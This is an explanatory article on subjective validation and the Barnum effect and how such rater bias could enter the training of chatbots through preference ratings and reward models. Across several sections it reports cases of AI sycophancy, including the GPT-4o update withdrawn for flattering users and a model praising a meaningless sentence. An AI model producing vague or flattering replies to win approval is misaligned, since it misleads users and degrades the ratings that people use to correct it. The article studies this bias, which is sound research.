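# Subjective validation as a bias in human feedback used to train language models

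## What is subjective validation, and how could it enter the training of a language model?

Subjective validation is the tendency to judge a statement correct because it seems to have personal meaning. Psychologists know it mainly from horoscopes, personality tests and psychic readings, where people accept remarks that would fit almost anyone as descriptions of themselves. Companies train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on human ratings of their replies. If raters mistake a sense of personal meaning for accuracy, training on their ratings could teach a model to write replies that feel perceptive but contain little information.

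The psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same personality sketch, telling each that it was their own test result. On average, they rated its accuracy 4.3 out of 5. The sketch included the statement "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself," which feels personal because readers connect it to their own memories. Almost everyone can recall lying awake over a stupid remark they made, and since nobody else knows about that night, the statement seems to reflect private knowledge of them.

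A chatbot can produce the same feeling. In *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope* (2024), the programmer Simon Willison describes asking ChatGPT what it could tell him about himself that he might not know, a question then popular online. The reply credited him with a "natural ability to create tools that are both technically robust and unexpectedly resourceful". Willison then checked ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores short notes from earlier conversations. It held a handful of items: he programmed in Python on a Mac, did some speaking and consulting, was setting up a project, and had written several open-source tools. The reply seemed personal because it mentioned two of the tools, but most programmers would gladly accept the same praise.

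### Generic replies and flattering replies

The psychologist David Marks introduced the term "subjective validation" with Richard Kammann in a 1980 book about psychics. *Subjective validation* (Marks, 2024) defines it as a bias by which a person considers a statement correct "if it has any personal meaning or significance to them". This definition is not limited to statements about character, so it would also cover a dream that seems to match the next day's news.

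The Barnum effect, also called the Forer effect, is a narrower tendency to rate statements that are true of nearly everyone as accurate descriptions of oneself. The Skeptic's Dictionary entry *Barnum effect* classes it as a type of subjective validation. It is named after the showman P. T. Barnum, who liked to have a little something for everybody. Dickson and Kelly (1985) reviewed the research in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* and listed the common kinds of Barnum statement. Some are vague, and some are double-headed, so that one half or the other is bound to apply, such as "you are generally cheerful and optimistic but get depressed at times". Others state what is typical of the reader's group, as when a psychologist tells a student that studying is not always easy, and others are flattering.

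Dickson and Kelly object to treating people who accept Barnum statements as gullible, since the statements do fit them. People can go wrong in what they infer from the fit. How much they can infer depends on the statement's base rate, the share of people of whom it is true. Suppose that a fortune-teller who knows her client is always right, and that one who knows nothing about the client is right at the base rate. A true statement with a base rate of 95% then multiplies the odds that she knows the client by 1/0.95, or only about 1.05, while one with a base rate of 2% multiplies them by 50. A client who is equally impressed by both statements has confused fit with knowledge. In a chatbot's reply, the equivalent of a low base rate is specificity, the degree to which the reply fits this person or question and would not fit others.

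Sycophancy is a different fault from subjective validation. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, describe it as a model's tendency to agree with users, flatter or affirm them and protect their self-image, even when independent judgement or criticism would be more useful. A popular earlier definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues, is narrower and covers only replies that follow the user's beliefs rather than the truth. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, separate praise from agreement, because a model can praise a user extravagantly while disagreeing with them, or agree without praising them.

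A chatbot's reply can be generic or flattering without being both, as two real replies show. In February 2023 a journalist, Martin Bryant, posted what Microsoft's Bing chatbot had written about him. Part of it was criticism: he sometimes "makes assumptions or generalizations that may not be accurate or fair", and he could be more open-minded. Eden (2023), in *How much of AI's recent success is due to the Forer Effect?*, invited readers to imagine that the paragraph was about them. It could describe anyone, but it isn't flattering. Vennemeyer and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a sentence with no real content, "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", presented as the thought of a user who was a teacher. The model called the tension between "jumble" and "balance" "genuinely interesting". This reply is flattering but specific, because the compliment would fit hardly any other sentence.

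Willison's reply was both generic and flattering, which is perhaps why people tend to treat the two faults as one. The difference matters for any remedy, because a company that told its raters to reward personal detail might get rid of the Bing paragraph but keep the compliment about "jumble".

### How ratings become training

Developers first train a language model to predict text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B, given the start of a sentence about the US president in 2006, named George W. Bush and then continued with unrelated text about online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. To turn such a model into an assistant, developers then train it on examples of questions with good answers. Next they collect preference data (records of which of two or more replies a rater preferred) and use it to build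 a reward model, a second model that scores replies. Finally, they train the language model to produce replies that score well.

In a typical set-up for collecting feedback, used in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants saw a query with two replies side by side and marked which they would prefer to receive, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". These judgements are noisy. When participants repeated 75 of the comparisons in a later session, they favoured the same reply 68% of the time, and only 58.6% of the time when their first preference had been slight.

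The usual reward model deals with this noise by treating each choice as a matter of probability. It rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives replies A and B the scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the formula gives 1/1.37, or about 0.73, so raters should pick A about 73 times in 100. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices raters made in thousands of recorded comparisons as probable as possible.

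The formula does not account for why a rater prefers a reply. Suppose the two replies in each pair are equally useful, but one is vaguer and easier for readers to apply to themselves. If raters pick the vaguer reply 55 times in 100, the best-fitting scores will put it about 0.2 ahead, just as they would if raters found it slightly more helpful. These choices alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. A reward model might still learn to tell them apart if raters preferred less vague replies in other comparisons, but that evidence would also come from raters.

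In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes replies to a prompt and the reward model scores them. The developer then updates the language model to make higher-rated replies more likely and lower-rated ones less likely, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative since 2023, trains the language model directly on the recorded choices, without a separate reward model. A bias in those choices would reach the language model with this method too.

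Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. One would expect a rater's feeling of being understood to influence these preferences. Raters can judge only by feeling whether a paragraph about their own creativity is insightful, whereas they can look up a fact such as who was president in 2006.

Besides paired comparisons, reward can come from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that chatbot companies collect from users. OpenAI added these ratings as a reward signal in an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, and acknowledged that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Developers also use LLM judges, which are language models that compare or score replies in place of a person. Such a judge has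 no life story for a Barnum statement to match, but it may reproduce preferences it learned from human ratings in its own training.

Subjective validation cannot affect rewards based on checkable answers. A program compares the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, so a reply that only sounds right gets no reward. Such rewards have made up a growing part of training since late 2024, but they are of little use for a question like Willison's, because nobody has a correct answer to check the reply against.

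### Whose reply is it?

How subjective validation could get into the ratings depends on who gives them. Users who press thumbs-up on a reply to their own question can compare it with their own memories and worries, and if the reply is about them, they are in a position much like that of Forer's students. In a recent case, people have asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to tell their fortunes, and many of those who give a clear verdict on social media call the readings highly accurate. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) attributes much of this to users fitting general statements to their own circumstances, but notes that people are more likely to post about accurate readings than inaccurate ones. Rating a reply to one's own question is not enough for subjective validation, since some replies, such as a function that sorts a list, offer little personal meaning to find.

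A paid annotator who compares two replies to a stranger's question has no private memories of that person with which to confirm a remark such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself". Subjective validation in the strict sense therefore cannot act in the same way as when people judge replies about themselves. The annotator may try to imagine how the stranger would feel, or may like warm and sweeping prose. Either habit could favour the same replies as subjective validation, but each is a separate error and needs its own evidence. Annotators who write the prompts themselves and then judge the replies are an intermediate case, and their personal stake depends on whether they ask about their own lives or invent a question for the job.

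People who talk with a chatbot can judge the conversation differently from outsiders. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) had 39 crowd workers hold 314 conversations with chatbots and rate each one afterwards. Three outside annotators then rated 96 of the conversations, under instructions to judge as if they were the user. The rank correlation between the users' liking and the outsiders', where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.14 for conversations about an emotional experience and 0.35 for conversations about a factual topic. The users' liking correlated strongly with their own impression that the chatbot talked the way they did (0.75 and 0.67), but not reliably with the outsiders' ratings of that same similarity.

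Some of this gap is noise, because the outside annotators agreed poorly among themselves. The experiment also concerned style of speech, and nobody in it received a Barnum statement. Still, the results cast doubt on the assumption that outsiders can stand in for users by imagining the user's perspective. Users were responding to something in these conversations that outsiders reading the same text did not pick up. The correlations cannot show whether this made the users better or worse judges.

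### Three claims

People suspected that ratings encourage vagueness decades before ChatGPT. Dickson and Kelly noted in 1985 that clients' praise may reward clinicians more for vague and general readings than for accurate and specific ones. The web developer Baldur Bjarnason (2023) made the same point about ChatGPT: "Answers that feel more accurate get rated as more accurate and promoted." This idea combines three claims, and some could be true without the others.

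One psychological claim is that people overrate general, flattering or widely true statements about themselves. Researchers can test this without a language model, though they could also test whether the result changes when people believe an AI system wrote the statements.

The psychological findings do not establish that subjective validation affects the ratings used in training. Many annotators judge replies to other people, about matters unrelated to anyone's personality. They also compare two replies, whereas Forer's students each saw a single sketch. A vague reply that impresses on its own may be less impressive beside a specific one. Only the preference data can show whether raters favour the vaguer or more validating reply when the two are otherwise equally good.

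The remaining claim is that training enlarges the error, making the finished model more generic or more validating than the raters' choices would suggest. If raters pick the vaguer reply 55 times in 100, as in the earlier example, a model that copied their taste would be vague slightly more often than not. A procedure that always took the higher-scoring reply of each pair would choose the vague one every time. Real training falls somewhere between these cases because developers also use other reward signals and limit how far the model may drift from its starting point, and exactly where it falls has to be measured.

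## When do people accept general statements as descriptions of themselves?

Most of the evidence that people overrate how well general statements describe them comes from variations on one classroom experiment. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Forer recalls an argument with a night-club graphologist, who read character from handwriting and said his work was scientific because his clients confirmed his readings. Forer answered that a psychologist could write a reading blindfolded and get just as much agreement.

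Forer demonstrated the point on his introductory psychology class. The students had heard him discuss his Diagnostic Interest Blank, a form that covered hobbies, reading, secret hopes and similar topics, and they asked to take it. A week later, each of the 39 students received a typed sketch with their own name on it. All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, most of them from a newsstand astrology book. A quiz was due that day, so Forer could seat the students two places apart without arousing suspicion. They rated how well the test revealed personality and how well the sketch revealed their own basic characteristics, each from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). They then marked each statement true, false or uncertain.

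Sixteen students gave the sketch a 5, 18 gave it a 4, four gave it a 3 and one gave it a 2. The test got 13 fives, 25 fours and one three. Forer printed no averages, but these counts give 4.26 for the sketch and 4.31 for the test. Later accounts give the sketch's average as 4.26 or 4.3, which is the same figure rounded differently.

The students were more discriminating when they judged the statements individually, accepting 10.2 of the 13 on average. All but one agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, and the same number agreed that they sometimes had serious doubts about their decisions. Only 18 agreed that their sexual adjustment had presented problems, and only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. Just two students accepted all 13 statements, so at least 14 of the 16 who gave the sketch a perfect score had not accepted everything in it.

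Students' ratings of the sketch rose with the number of statements they accepted, but their ratings of the test showed no significant relationship to that number. The most critical student accepted five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but gave the test a 4. Forer concluded that minimal agreement is enough to make people accept a whole sketch, and that they then uncritically accept the test as well. He called asking clients whether a description is right "personal validation". He thought it was a fallacious way to validate a test because it assumes that clients see themselves objectively and understand other people. He also concluded that overall verdicts are more misleading than judgements of individual statements, and a thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply is an overall verdict.

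Three weeks later, after the students had learned of the trick, Forer asked the 32 who were present to recall their ratings in writing. Sixteen had given the sketch a five, but only eight remembered doing so, and nobody remembered a higher rating than they had given. Forer thought the students were protecting their wounded self-esteem. Whatever the cause, people's memory of how much a description impressed them is unreliable once they have learned that it was generic.

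Forer wrote that the group of students "had been gulled". But he gave none of them a sketch based on their own answers, so his results cannot show whether they would have preferred one.

### The Barnum effect gets its name

Before Forer, the psychologist Donald Paterson played the same trick in talks to luncheon clubs, using a sketch of his own to tell listeners that they worried at times "but not to excess". He called such writing "personality description after the manner of P. T. Barnum", and his colleague Meehl (1956), in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, shortened this to "Barnum effect".

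Meehl was criticizing the psychologist who wrote the report. He wanted a derogatory term for clinical procedures whose descriptions fit the patient mainly because they are trivial. Any bolder claim in them, which may be wrong, is hard to notice among the safe ones. He remarked that it is not very illuminating to say that a known psychiatric patient has some trouble relating emotionally to others.

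His argument rested on base rates. When a trait is very common or very rare in a clinic, using even a test with some validity can produce more mistakes than ignoring it. Suppose that 95% of patients have trouble relating to others, and that a test correctly classifies 90% of those who have this trouble and 90% of those who do not. A psychologist who follows the test will be wrong about 10% of patients, while one who ignores it and writes that every patient has the trouble will be wrong about 5%, without learning anything about any of them. If the patients rated these reports for accuracy, they would favour the psychologist who ignored the test.

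### Later tests

Forer's subjects were beginners in psychology. Ross Stagner studied personnel managers, who assess people for a living, in *The Gullibility of Personnel Managers* (1958). According to Dickson and Kelly, he found that the managers accepted Barnum descriptions as readily as college students and industrial supervisors did. But *Gullibility and Psychometrics* (Hunt and Biggs, 2011), which used a personality questionnaire called the 15FQ+, concluded that employees "may not be quite so gullible" about false descriptions as researchers have often reported.

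The effect has persisted among students. *The Barnum Effect*, a teaching page from Cal State Fullerton, reports that whenever the instructor revealed that everyone had received the same description, one student would protest that the high rating had been right, "because you gave everyone MY description!" The instructor later moved the test to a computer and let sceptics retake it with different answers to see whether the description changed. Some students learned to check, but many still rated the description as very accurate.

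The largest recent test is reported in *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (Gonthier and Thomassin, 2024). Five cohorts of psychology undergraduates, 2,269 in all, took a short fake test online before their first course in psychological measurement. 85% rated the test's effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it as future psychologists. Both questions were about the test, not the description, so the nearest comparison is with the ratings Forer's students gave his Diagnostic Interest Blank, which 38 out of 39 rated at least a 4. The scales differ too much to say that the effect has weakened. About 340 of the undergraduates did not rate the fake test's effectiveness above neutral, even though they had not yet been taught how to evaluate a test.

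The figure for willingness to use the test is more troubling. These students were prepared to use it on other people because it had seemed to work on them. Forer had criticised this same reasoning, in which people trust a test because they like its description of them.

### What raises or lowers acceptance

Since the 1950s psychologists have varied almost every part of Forer's procedure. Dickson and Kelly reviewed much of this work in 1985 and reported the failures along with the successes.

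People tend to rate a general description as more accurate when they believe it is about them personally. Snyder and Larsen found this in 1972 when they gave people the same description but told some that it had been derived specifically for them and others that it was generally true of people. At least five later studies found the same. Two others, by Collins and colleagues in 1977 and by Hinrichsen and Bradley in 1974, found no significant difference, although most of their results were in the same direction. Hinrichsen and Bradley had matched their groups on prior opinions of psychological tests, which may partly explain the discrepancy.

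One of the best-supported conditions is that people believe the statement is meant for them personally. A chatbot meets this condition without deception, because its reply to a question about the user really is addressed to that user.

**Favourable content.** In 1955 Norman Sundberg had two judges sort the statements in accepted and rejected descriptions by how favourable they were. The most accepted descriptions contained five times as many favourable statements as unfavourable ones, and the least accepted contained twice as many. Later researchers wrote favourable and unfavourable versions in advance, and at least five studies found that readers preferred the favourable one. The exception is a 1973 study by Dmitruk, Collins and Clinger, which found both versions equally acceptable but relied on judges' assessments of readers' comments instead of readers' own ratings. When two later teams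 repeated the experiment and asked readers for ratings, the favourable version scored higher.

It is hard to know how much of this preference is due to flattery. Snyder and Shenkel pointed out in 1976 that making a statement less favourable also changes how many people it is true of. "You are generally honest" is kinder than "You are generally dishonest", and it is also true of more readers. To isolate the effect of flattery, an experiment would have to change a statement's tone without changing how many people it is true of, and most experiments did not do this.

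Forer's own counts suggest that the two influences are separate. Flattery may help, but people can accept a common weakness more readily than a strength they are unsure of. All but one student accepted each of the unflattering statements about self-criticism and doubt, while only 23 accepted the more flattering statement that they had a great deal of unused capacity.

People accept Barnum descriptions from a wide range of supposed sources. The Center for Inquiry (1991) lists palmistry, Tarot cards, graphology, interviews and standard psychological tests. It is less clear whether some of these procedures impress readers more than others. In 1974 Snyder told readers that a description came from an interview, an objective test or a projective test, in which people respond to ambiguous material such as inkblots. In 1967 Lattal and Lattal told some students that a drawing test was valid and others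 that it was invalid. Collins and colleagues compared a real personality test with a satirical one.

Two studies examined whether the standing of the source affects how accurate people rate a description of themselves. In 1963 Ulrich and colleagues had inexperienced students test a friend and give them a Barnum description as the result. They compared the friends' ratings with those from an earlier experiment in which a psychologist had delivered the description. Snyder and Larsen compared a clinical psychologist with a graduate student as the source. The averages below come from Dickson and Kelly's review, and higher numbers mean greater rated accuracy.

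| Study | Supposed source | Readers | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder, 1974 | Projective test | 26 | 4.54 |
| | Interview | 28 | 4.36 |
| | Objective test | 27 | 4.22 |
| Lattal and Lattal, 1967 | "Valid" drawing test | 24 | 4.29 |
| | "Invalid" drawing test | 27 | 3.55 |
| Collins and colleagues, 1977 | Real personality test | 16 | 4.06 |
| | Satirical test | 13 | 3.84 |
| Ulrich and colleagues, 1963 | Psychologist | 57 | 4.38 |
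| | Inexperienced student | 79 | 4.05 |
| Snyder and Larsen, 1972 | Clinical psychologist | 20 | 4.6 |
| | Graduate student | 20 | 4.6 |

Only Snyder's 1974 differences were statistically significant. Dickson and Kelly conclude that projective tests have a slight advantage and that the standing of the source makes little difference to ordinary descriptions. The table's evidence for no difference is weaker than their conclusion suggests. In the experiment by Collins and colleagues, the two averages would have had to differ by nearly 0.6 to reach significance, if individual ratings varied about as much as Forer's did. The 0.33 gap between Ulrich's psychologist and students is about the same size as the gap between Snyder's projective and objective tests, but it comes from two separate experiments. Lattal and Lattal never checked whether their students believed what they were told about the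 drawing test.

Some of the other figures in the review are doubtful. For a 1975 study by Orpen and Jamotte, it gives averages of 3.48 for a computer, 3.48 for a psychologist and 2.37 for a fellow student, with 29 readers in each group, and reports no significant difference. It would be surprising if a gap of more than a point were not significant with groups of that size, and 2.37 may be a misprint for 3.37. *Acceptance of general personality interpretations* (Snyder, Larsen and Bloom, 1976) found no difference between psychological, graphological and astrological labels. Yet Dickson and Kelly report that 26 readers in that study gave an average of 4.54 for the projective test, against about 3.5 for the other two. They give the same numbers for Snyder's 1974 experiment, so they probably copied them into the wrong place.

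The status of the person giving a description seems to matter more when the description is unfavourable. Dickson and Kelly conclude that people accept such descriptions more readily from someone of high standing. In 1984 Baillargeon and Danis predicted that a computer printout would have the same advantage over a handwritten report, but found that it did not. Snyder and Larsen had likewise found no significant difference between computer-scored and handwritten results. In both experiments the computer seemed only to have scored a test and printed the result, which is much less than a chatbot does when it discusses a user's character.

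Orpen and Jamotte found that people with a strong need for social approval rated Barnum descriptions as more accurate. In a 1965 study by Donald Mosher, such people accepted favourable descriptions more readily and unfavourable ones less readily, with correlations of about 0.3 in size. Several studies also found higher acceptance among people who believe their lives are determined more by outside forces than by their own actions, but in Snyder's 1974 experiment this relationship was too weak to be significant. Most researchers found no overall difference between men and women, though *Sex, Gullibility, and the Barnum Effect* notes that sex may matter in particular situations.

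Training in psychology may make people somewhat less likely to accept general statements about themselves. In 1977 Roger Greene found that students in a senior class for psychology majors gave lower ratings than students minoring in psychology. In 1960 Bachrach and Pattishall found that undergraduates endorsed more Barnum statements about themselves than psychiatric residents did, although both groups were equally likely to attribute the statements to other people. Stagner's finding about managers counts against this explanation if, as the Fullerton page supposes, the managers' training should have warned them.

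### Why general statements feel personal

These experiments recorded ratings and not what went through readers' minds, so the proposed mechanisms are largely inferences from which statements people accept.

One proposal is that readers test a statement by searching their memory for an instance that confirms it, and accept the statement if they find one. For example, Forer's seventh statement is that at times you have serious doubts about whether you made the right decision. Because of the words "at times", the many decisions a reader made without a second thought do not count against it, so the search is very unlikely to end in disagreement.

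Readers also give vague terms a specific meaning from their own lives. On reading that they have "a great deal of unused capacity", one person may think of abandoned piano lessons and another of a degree they never took. In Forer's class, only one student called this statement false, but 15 marked it uncertain, which suggests that its vagueness made students less likely to reject it but did not guarantee that they would accept it.

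Readers also accept general statements because they lack a comparison with other people. Forer argued that almost everyone has almost every psychological trait, but in differing degrees. Being told that you worry gives you little information unless you are also told whether you worry more than others, and readers know their own worries far better than anyone else's. He compared this with students who recognise their own problems in textbooks of abnormal psychology. In line with his argument, people in studies from 1972 and 1978 rated a description as truer of themselves than of people in general. A wish to look good could explain some of this difference, since the result also depended on how favourable the description was.

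Motive partly explains why people prefer favourable information. Those who want approval have a reason to agree with praise and dispute criticism, and Mosher's results fit that pattern. But a desire for approval cannot fully explain why almost an entire class agrees that it is self-critical, unless admitting to self-criticism is a way of looking thoughtful.

A description may also change how readers see themselves before they judge whether it fits. Marks and Kammann found that students would accept even specific, inaccurate feedback to some extent, and attributed much of the Barnum effect to suggestion. In a 1974 experiment, Delaney and Woodyard gave people an astrological profile that described them as either high or low in dominance and in liking for change. Those given the "high" profile then rated themselves significantly higher on these traits in parts of a personality inventory. They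 may have searched their memories for confirmation, and someone who has just recalled several occasions of taking charge may well feel dominant. The same could happen to a user who reads a chatbot's account of their character before deciding whether to give it a thumbs-up. Delaney and Woodyard measured only what people said about themselves, so it is unclear whether anyone's behavior changed.

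## Can people tell a description made for them from one made for anybody?

In the late 1970s, before Dickson and Kelly made the same point, C. Layne objected that people who accept Barnum statements are not making a mistake, because most of these statements are true of them. Layne also had evidence that people's ratings followed their actual traits. Poškus (2014), in *A New Way of Looking at the Barnum Effect*, accepts much of this objection but cites Layne's own finding that people accept a statement more readily as feedback than as a questionnaire item. The statement is equally true in both cases, so its truth cannot be the whole reason people accept it.

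A true description does not establish that its writer knew anything about the reader. How strong the evidence is depends on the base rates of its statements, meaning how often they are true of people in general.

### True statements that carry little information

Information theory measures in bits how much a true statement reveals, where one bit is what a person learns from the result of a fair coin toss. A statement that proves true carries

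log2(1 / base rate)

bits. With a base rate of 90%, that is log2(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits. With a base rate of 5%, it is log2(1/0.05), or 4.3 bits, about 28 times as much.

Suppose one person writes ten statements that are true of most people, such as "You sometimes regret things you have said". Another writes ten that are true of few people, such as "You are a vegetarian", and gets three wrong.

| | Ten common statements | Ten rare statements |
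|---|---|---|
| Base rate of each | 90% | 5% |
| Number true of the reader | 9 | 7 |
| Share true of the reader | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Share true of other people | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.65 |

A reader who only counts correct statements will give the first description 9 out of 10 and the second 7. But if the statements are independent of one another, a writer who knew nothing about the readers would get at least nine of the common statements in the first description right for 74% of them, and at least seven of the rare statements in the second right for about one in 12 million.

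The last row of the table corrects the ratings by subtracting how well each description fits other people. Readers have trouble making this correction themselves. A psychology blog at Colby College describes a 1985 experiment in which Johnson and colleagues asked undergraduates how well various traits applied to themselves and to others. The students underestimated how common the traits were in others, even though the researchers had warned them to allow for the fact that they knew less about other people.

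A large difference does not guarantee insight. Dickson and Kelly give "You have two eyes, one brown and one grey" as an example of a statement that most people would reject. Someone could correctly say this to the right person just by looking at their face.

### Real, inverted, flattering and average

Poškus compared four kinds of feedback among first- and second-year university students in Lithuania. Of the 359 who filled in a 240-item personality questionnaire, 243 came back two to three weeks later for their results. Each received a sheet with their name and five statements, one for each Big Five trait (neuroticism, extraversion, openness to experience, agreeableness and conscientiousness). They rated the accuracy of the whole description from 1 to 7, then read it again and rated each statement separately.

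| Feedback | What the statements described | Students | Median rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | The student's own scores | 61 | 6 |
| Inverted | Low levels of traits on which the student scored average or above, high levels of the rest | 64 | 5 |
| Positive | Low neuroticism and high levels of the other four traits | 60 | 6 |
| Universally valid | Average levels of all five traits | 58 | 6 |

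The students rated only the inverted feedback significantly lower than the other kinds. Its ratings were about one standard deviation below those of the real feedback, 0.78 below the universally valid and 0.69 below the positive. The students therefore noticed to some extent when a description was wrong, but they rated a sheet that called them average in every respect about the same as one that reported their own scores.

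The description designed to be wrong still got 5 out of 7, but the inversion was milder than it sounds. If the students' scores followed the test's norms, about two in five fell into the average band on any given trait, and an inverted statement was only one category away from the truth for them. A full reversal seems to make even less difference in astrology. Dean and Kelly (2003), in *Is Astrology Relevant to Consciousness and Psi?*, report that people accepted reversed readings of their birth charts as readily as the ordinary ones, which is what we would expect if the ordinary readings contained no information about the client.

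The ratings of single statements give Layne some support. Everyone in the positive group read the same five flattering statements, yet students who had scored higher on conscientiousness were more likely to agree that they were highly conscientious (a correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.53 for extraversion). More neurotic students were less willing to accept that they were calm. The correlation was weaker for agreeableness and not significant for openness.

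Ratings of the whole description also correlated with ratings of its individual statements, at 0.25 to 0.64 across the four groups. Poškus concludes that an overall rating mixes a rational judgement of the statements with something less rational, and that only the second part should be called the "Barnum effect". He recommends collecting both kinds of rating and statistically removing the part of the overall rating that the statement ratings explain. When he did this in the positive group, the correlation between conscientiousness and the overall rating fell from 0.46 to 0.10.

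He also reports that some traits, including agreeableness, still predicted what was left. This evidence is weak because he calculated 140 such correlations and five reached the 5% significance level, while chance alone would produce about seven. The advice to collect both ratings does not depend on this result.

### Real feedback against Barnum feedback

Poškus's students each saw one description, but other researchers have compared real test results with a Barnum description. In 1955 Sundberg did this using the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long clinical questionnaire, and noted a tendency among women, though not men, to prefer the fake description. In 1970 Merrens and Richards found that people rated a general description more highly than descriptions drawn from their own test scores. This would be expected, because a real profile includes rarer, more specific statements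 and so has more chances to be wrong.

People can recognise that a description is general if asked. Greene argued in 1977 that researchers had been asking the wrong question. He asked students both whether a Barnum description was accurate and whether it described them as a unique person. Dickson and Kelly report that the students called it accurate but not unique to them, and realised that it would fit their classmates just as well.

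In 1984, Harris and Greene again asked students to rate both qualities, this time for three descriptions. One was based on the student's scores on the California Psychological Inventory (CPI), one was based on the inverse of those scores, and one was a Barnum description. Students rated the Barnum description the most accurate and the least individual.

Students found the inverted profile more individual than the Barnum description, even though the profile was deliberately wrong. A writer could therefore get high ratings for individuality by making specific false claims, so asking raters how individual a description is is useful only if they are also asked how accurate it is.

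It is also unclear whether people think about how unique a description is to them when nobody raises the question. Dickson and Kelly suspect that they do not, because people so often trust a test that gives them a Barnum description, as Forer's students did.

### Picking one's own description

A stricter test is to mix a person's real description with decoys written for other people and ask which one is theirs. Unlike an ordinary accuracy rating, this test measures how well other people's descriptions fit the same person. Raters of chatbot replies could take a similar test.

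The best-known experiment of this kind is *Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (Carlson, 1983), which *Nature* published in 1985. Carlson, a physicist, had astrologers write personality descriptions from volunteers' birth charts. Each volunteer then tried to pick their own description from a set of three, in which the other two were chosen at random. Volunteers who guessed would be right a third of the time, and the astrologers who advised Carlson predicted that volunteers would be right at least half the time. Volunteers also tried to pick their own CPI profile, a graph of 18 scores, from a set of three.

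Some descriptions might appeal to everybody, so Carlson gave the same sets to a control group whose own descriptions were not among them.

| Task | Volunteers who picked their own | Controls who picked the same description |
|---|---|---|
| Astrological description | 28 of 83 (34%) | 42 of 94 (45%) |
| CPI profile | 25 of 56 (45%) | 21 of 50 (42%) |

People with no connection to the CPI profiles picked them almost as often as the people they described, so the 45% result is little evidence of self-recognition, even though it is well above a third. The controls' 45% on the astrological descriptions is odd, because nothing about the controls could have guided their choice. Carlson attributed it to chance.

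He drew no conclusion about astrology from the volunteers' failure to recognise their astrological descriptions, because they had also failed to recognise their own results on the CPI, an established personality test. He suggested that the CPI graphs may have been hard to relate to, that volunteers may have avoided unflattering truths, that the CPI may measure traits by which people do not easily recognise themselves, or that people may be unable to recognise accurate descriptions of themselves.

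Ertel (2009), in *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests*, also objects to the design because choosing among three descriptions is harder than choosing between two, and decoys picked at random may closely resemble the real profile. One astrologer who withdrew complained that the three CPI profiles she received were often quite similar. Ertel also considers the samples too small and argues that Carlson should have counted first and second choices together. Counted that way, 73% of volunteers and 68% of controls put the volunteer's own CPI profile in the top two, but the difference is still not significant. Carlson's data could not rule out a true success rate as high as 57%, so they are weak evidence that people cannot recognize their own profiles at all.

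Ertel's reanalysis is more favourable to the astrologers, finding that they matched birth charts to CPI profiles slightly better than chance, at the margin of significance. In a more recent test by Clearer Thinking, astrologers matching charts to people did no better than guessing. If a birth chart contains no information about its owner, even people who know themselves well could not recognise themselves in an honest reading of it.

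Carlson asked volunteers to judge each section of a description separately, but he discarded these data because those who liked a description best overall tended to rank nearly all its sections first. He could not be sure that they had judged the sections independently. Poškus's students may have done something similar, since they rated the whole description before its parts. If so, some of the liking he hoped to isolate may have affected the ratings he used to remove it.

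Wyman and Vyse (2008) used an easier task in *Science versus the stars*. Their 52 college students completed a short Big Five questionnaire and gave their birth details. Each student later tried to tell their own personality summary from one decoy, and their own astrological summary from another. In *Why Are Millennials Turning to Astrology?*, Vyse reports success rates of 79% for the personality summaries and 46% for the astrological ones, where guessing would give 50%.

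If students either recognised their personality summary or guessed, a success rate of 79% implies that about 58% recognised it and half of the rest guessed right. The blogger Neuroskeptic (2012), in *Psychology vs Astrology*, was unimpressed because the students had answered the questionnaire only three weeks earlier. He acknowledged that some students' decoys may have come from someone very like them, which is not unlikely at a small college. When students were asked which of the four summaries fitted best, 55% chose their own personality summary, 10% another student's and 35% an astrological one.

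The same students showed a Barnum effect when they rated the summaries for accuracy. This contrast matters for designing rating procedures, because the students could tell the descriptions apart when they chose between them directly, an ability that high ratings of single descriptions can hide.

It is less certain what the students recognised. Robert Currey, in a critique on an astrology website, argues that the task is easy when a summary repeats a person's own answers. Someone who has just reported on a questionnaire that they are confident at parties will know to pick the summary that says "outgoing". He also points out that the astrological choice was harder because those summaries contained 29 statements, while the personality summaries covered only five traits.

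Currey was defending astrology, but his first objection applies to any test with decoys. A reader may pick the right description because of a clue that has nothing to do with insight. In *Meta-analyses of nearly 300 empirical studies*, Dean combined experiments in which people tried to pick their own astrological reading. The average result was equivalent to 51% correct in a choice between two across 11 studies that removed clues such as the name of the person's sun sign, and to 60% across seven studies that left such clues in. Willison could easily have picked ChatGPT's description of him from among decoys because it named two of his tools, but that would not have shown that the rest of it was perceptive.

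### When people do notice the difference

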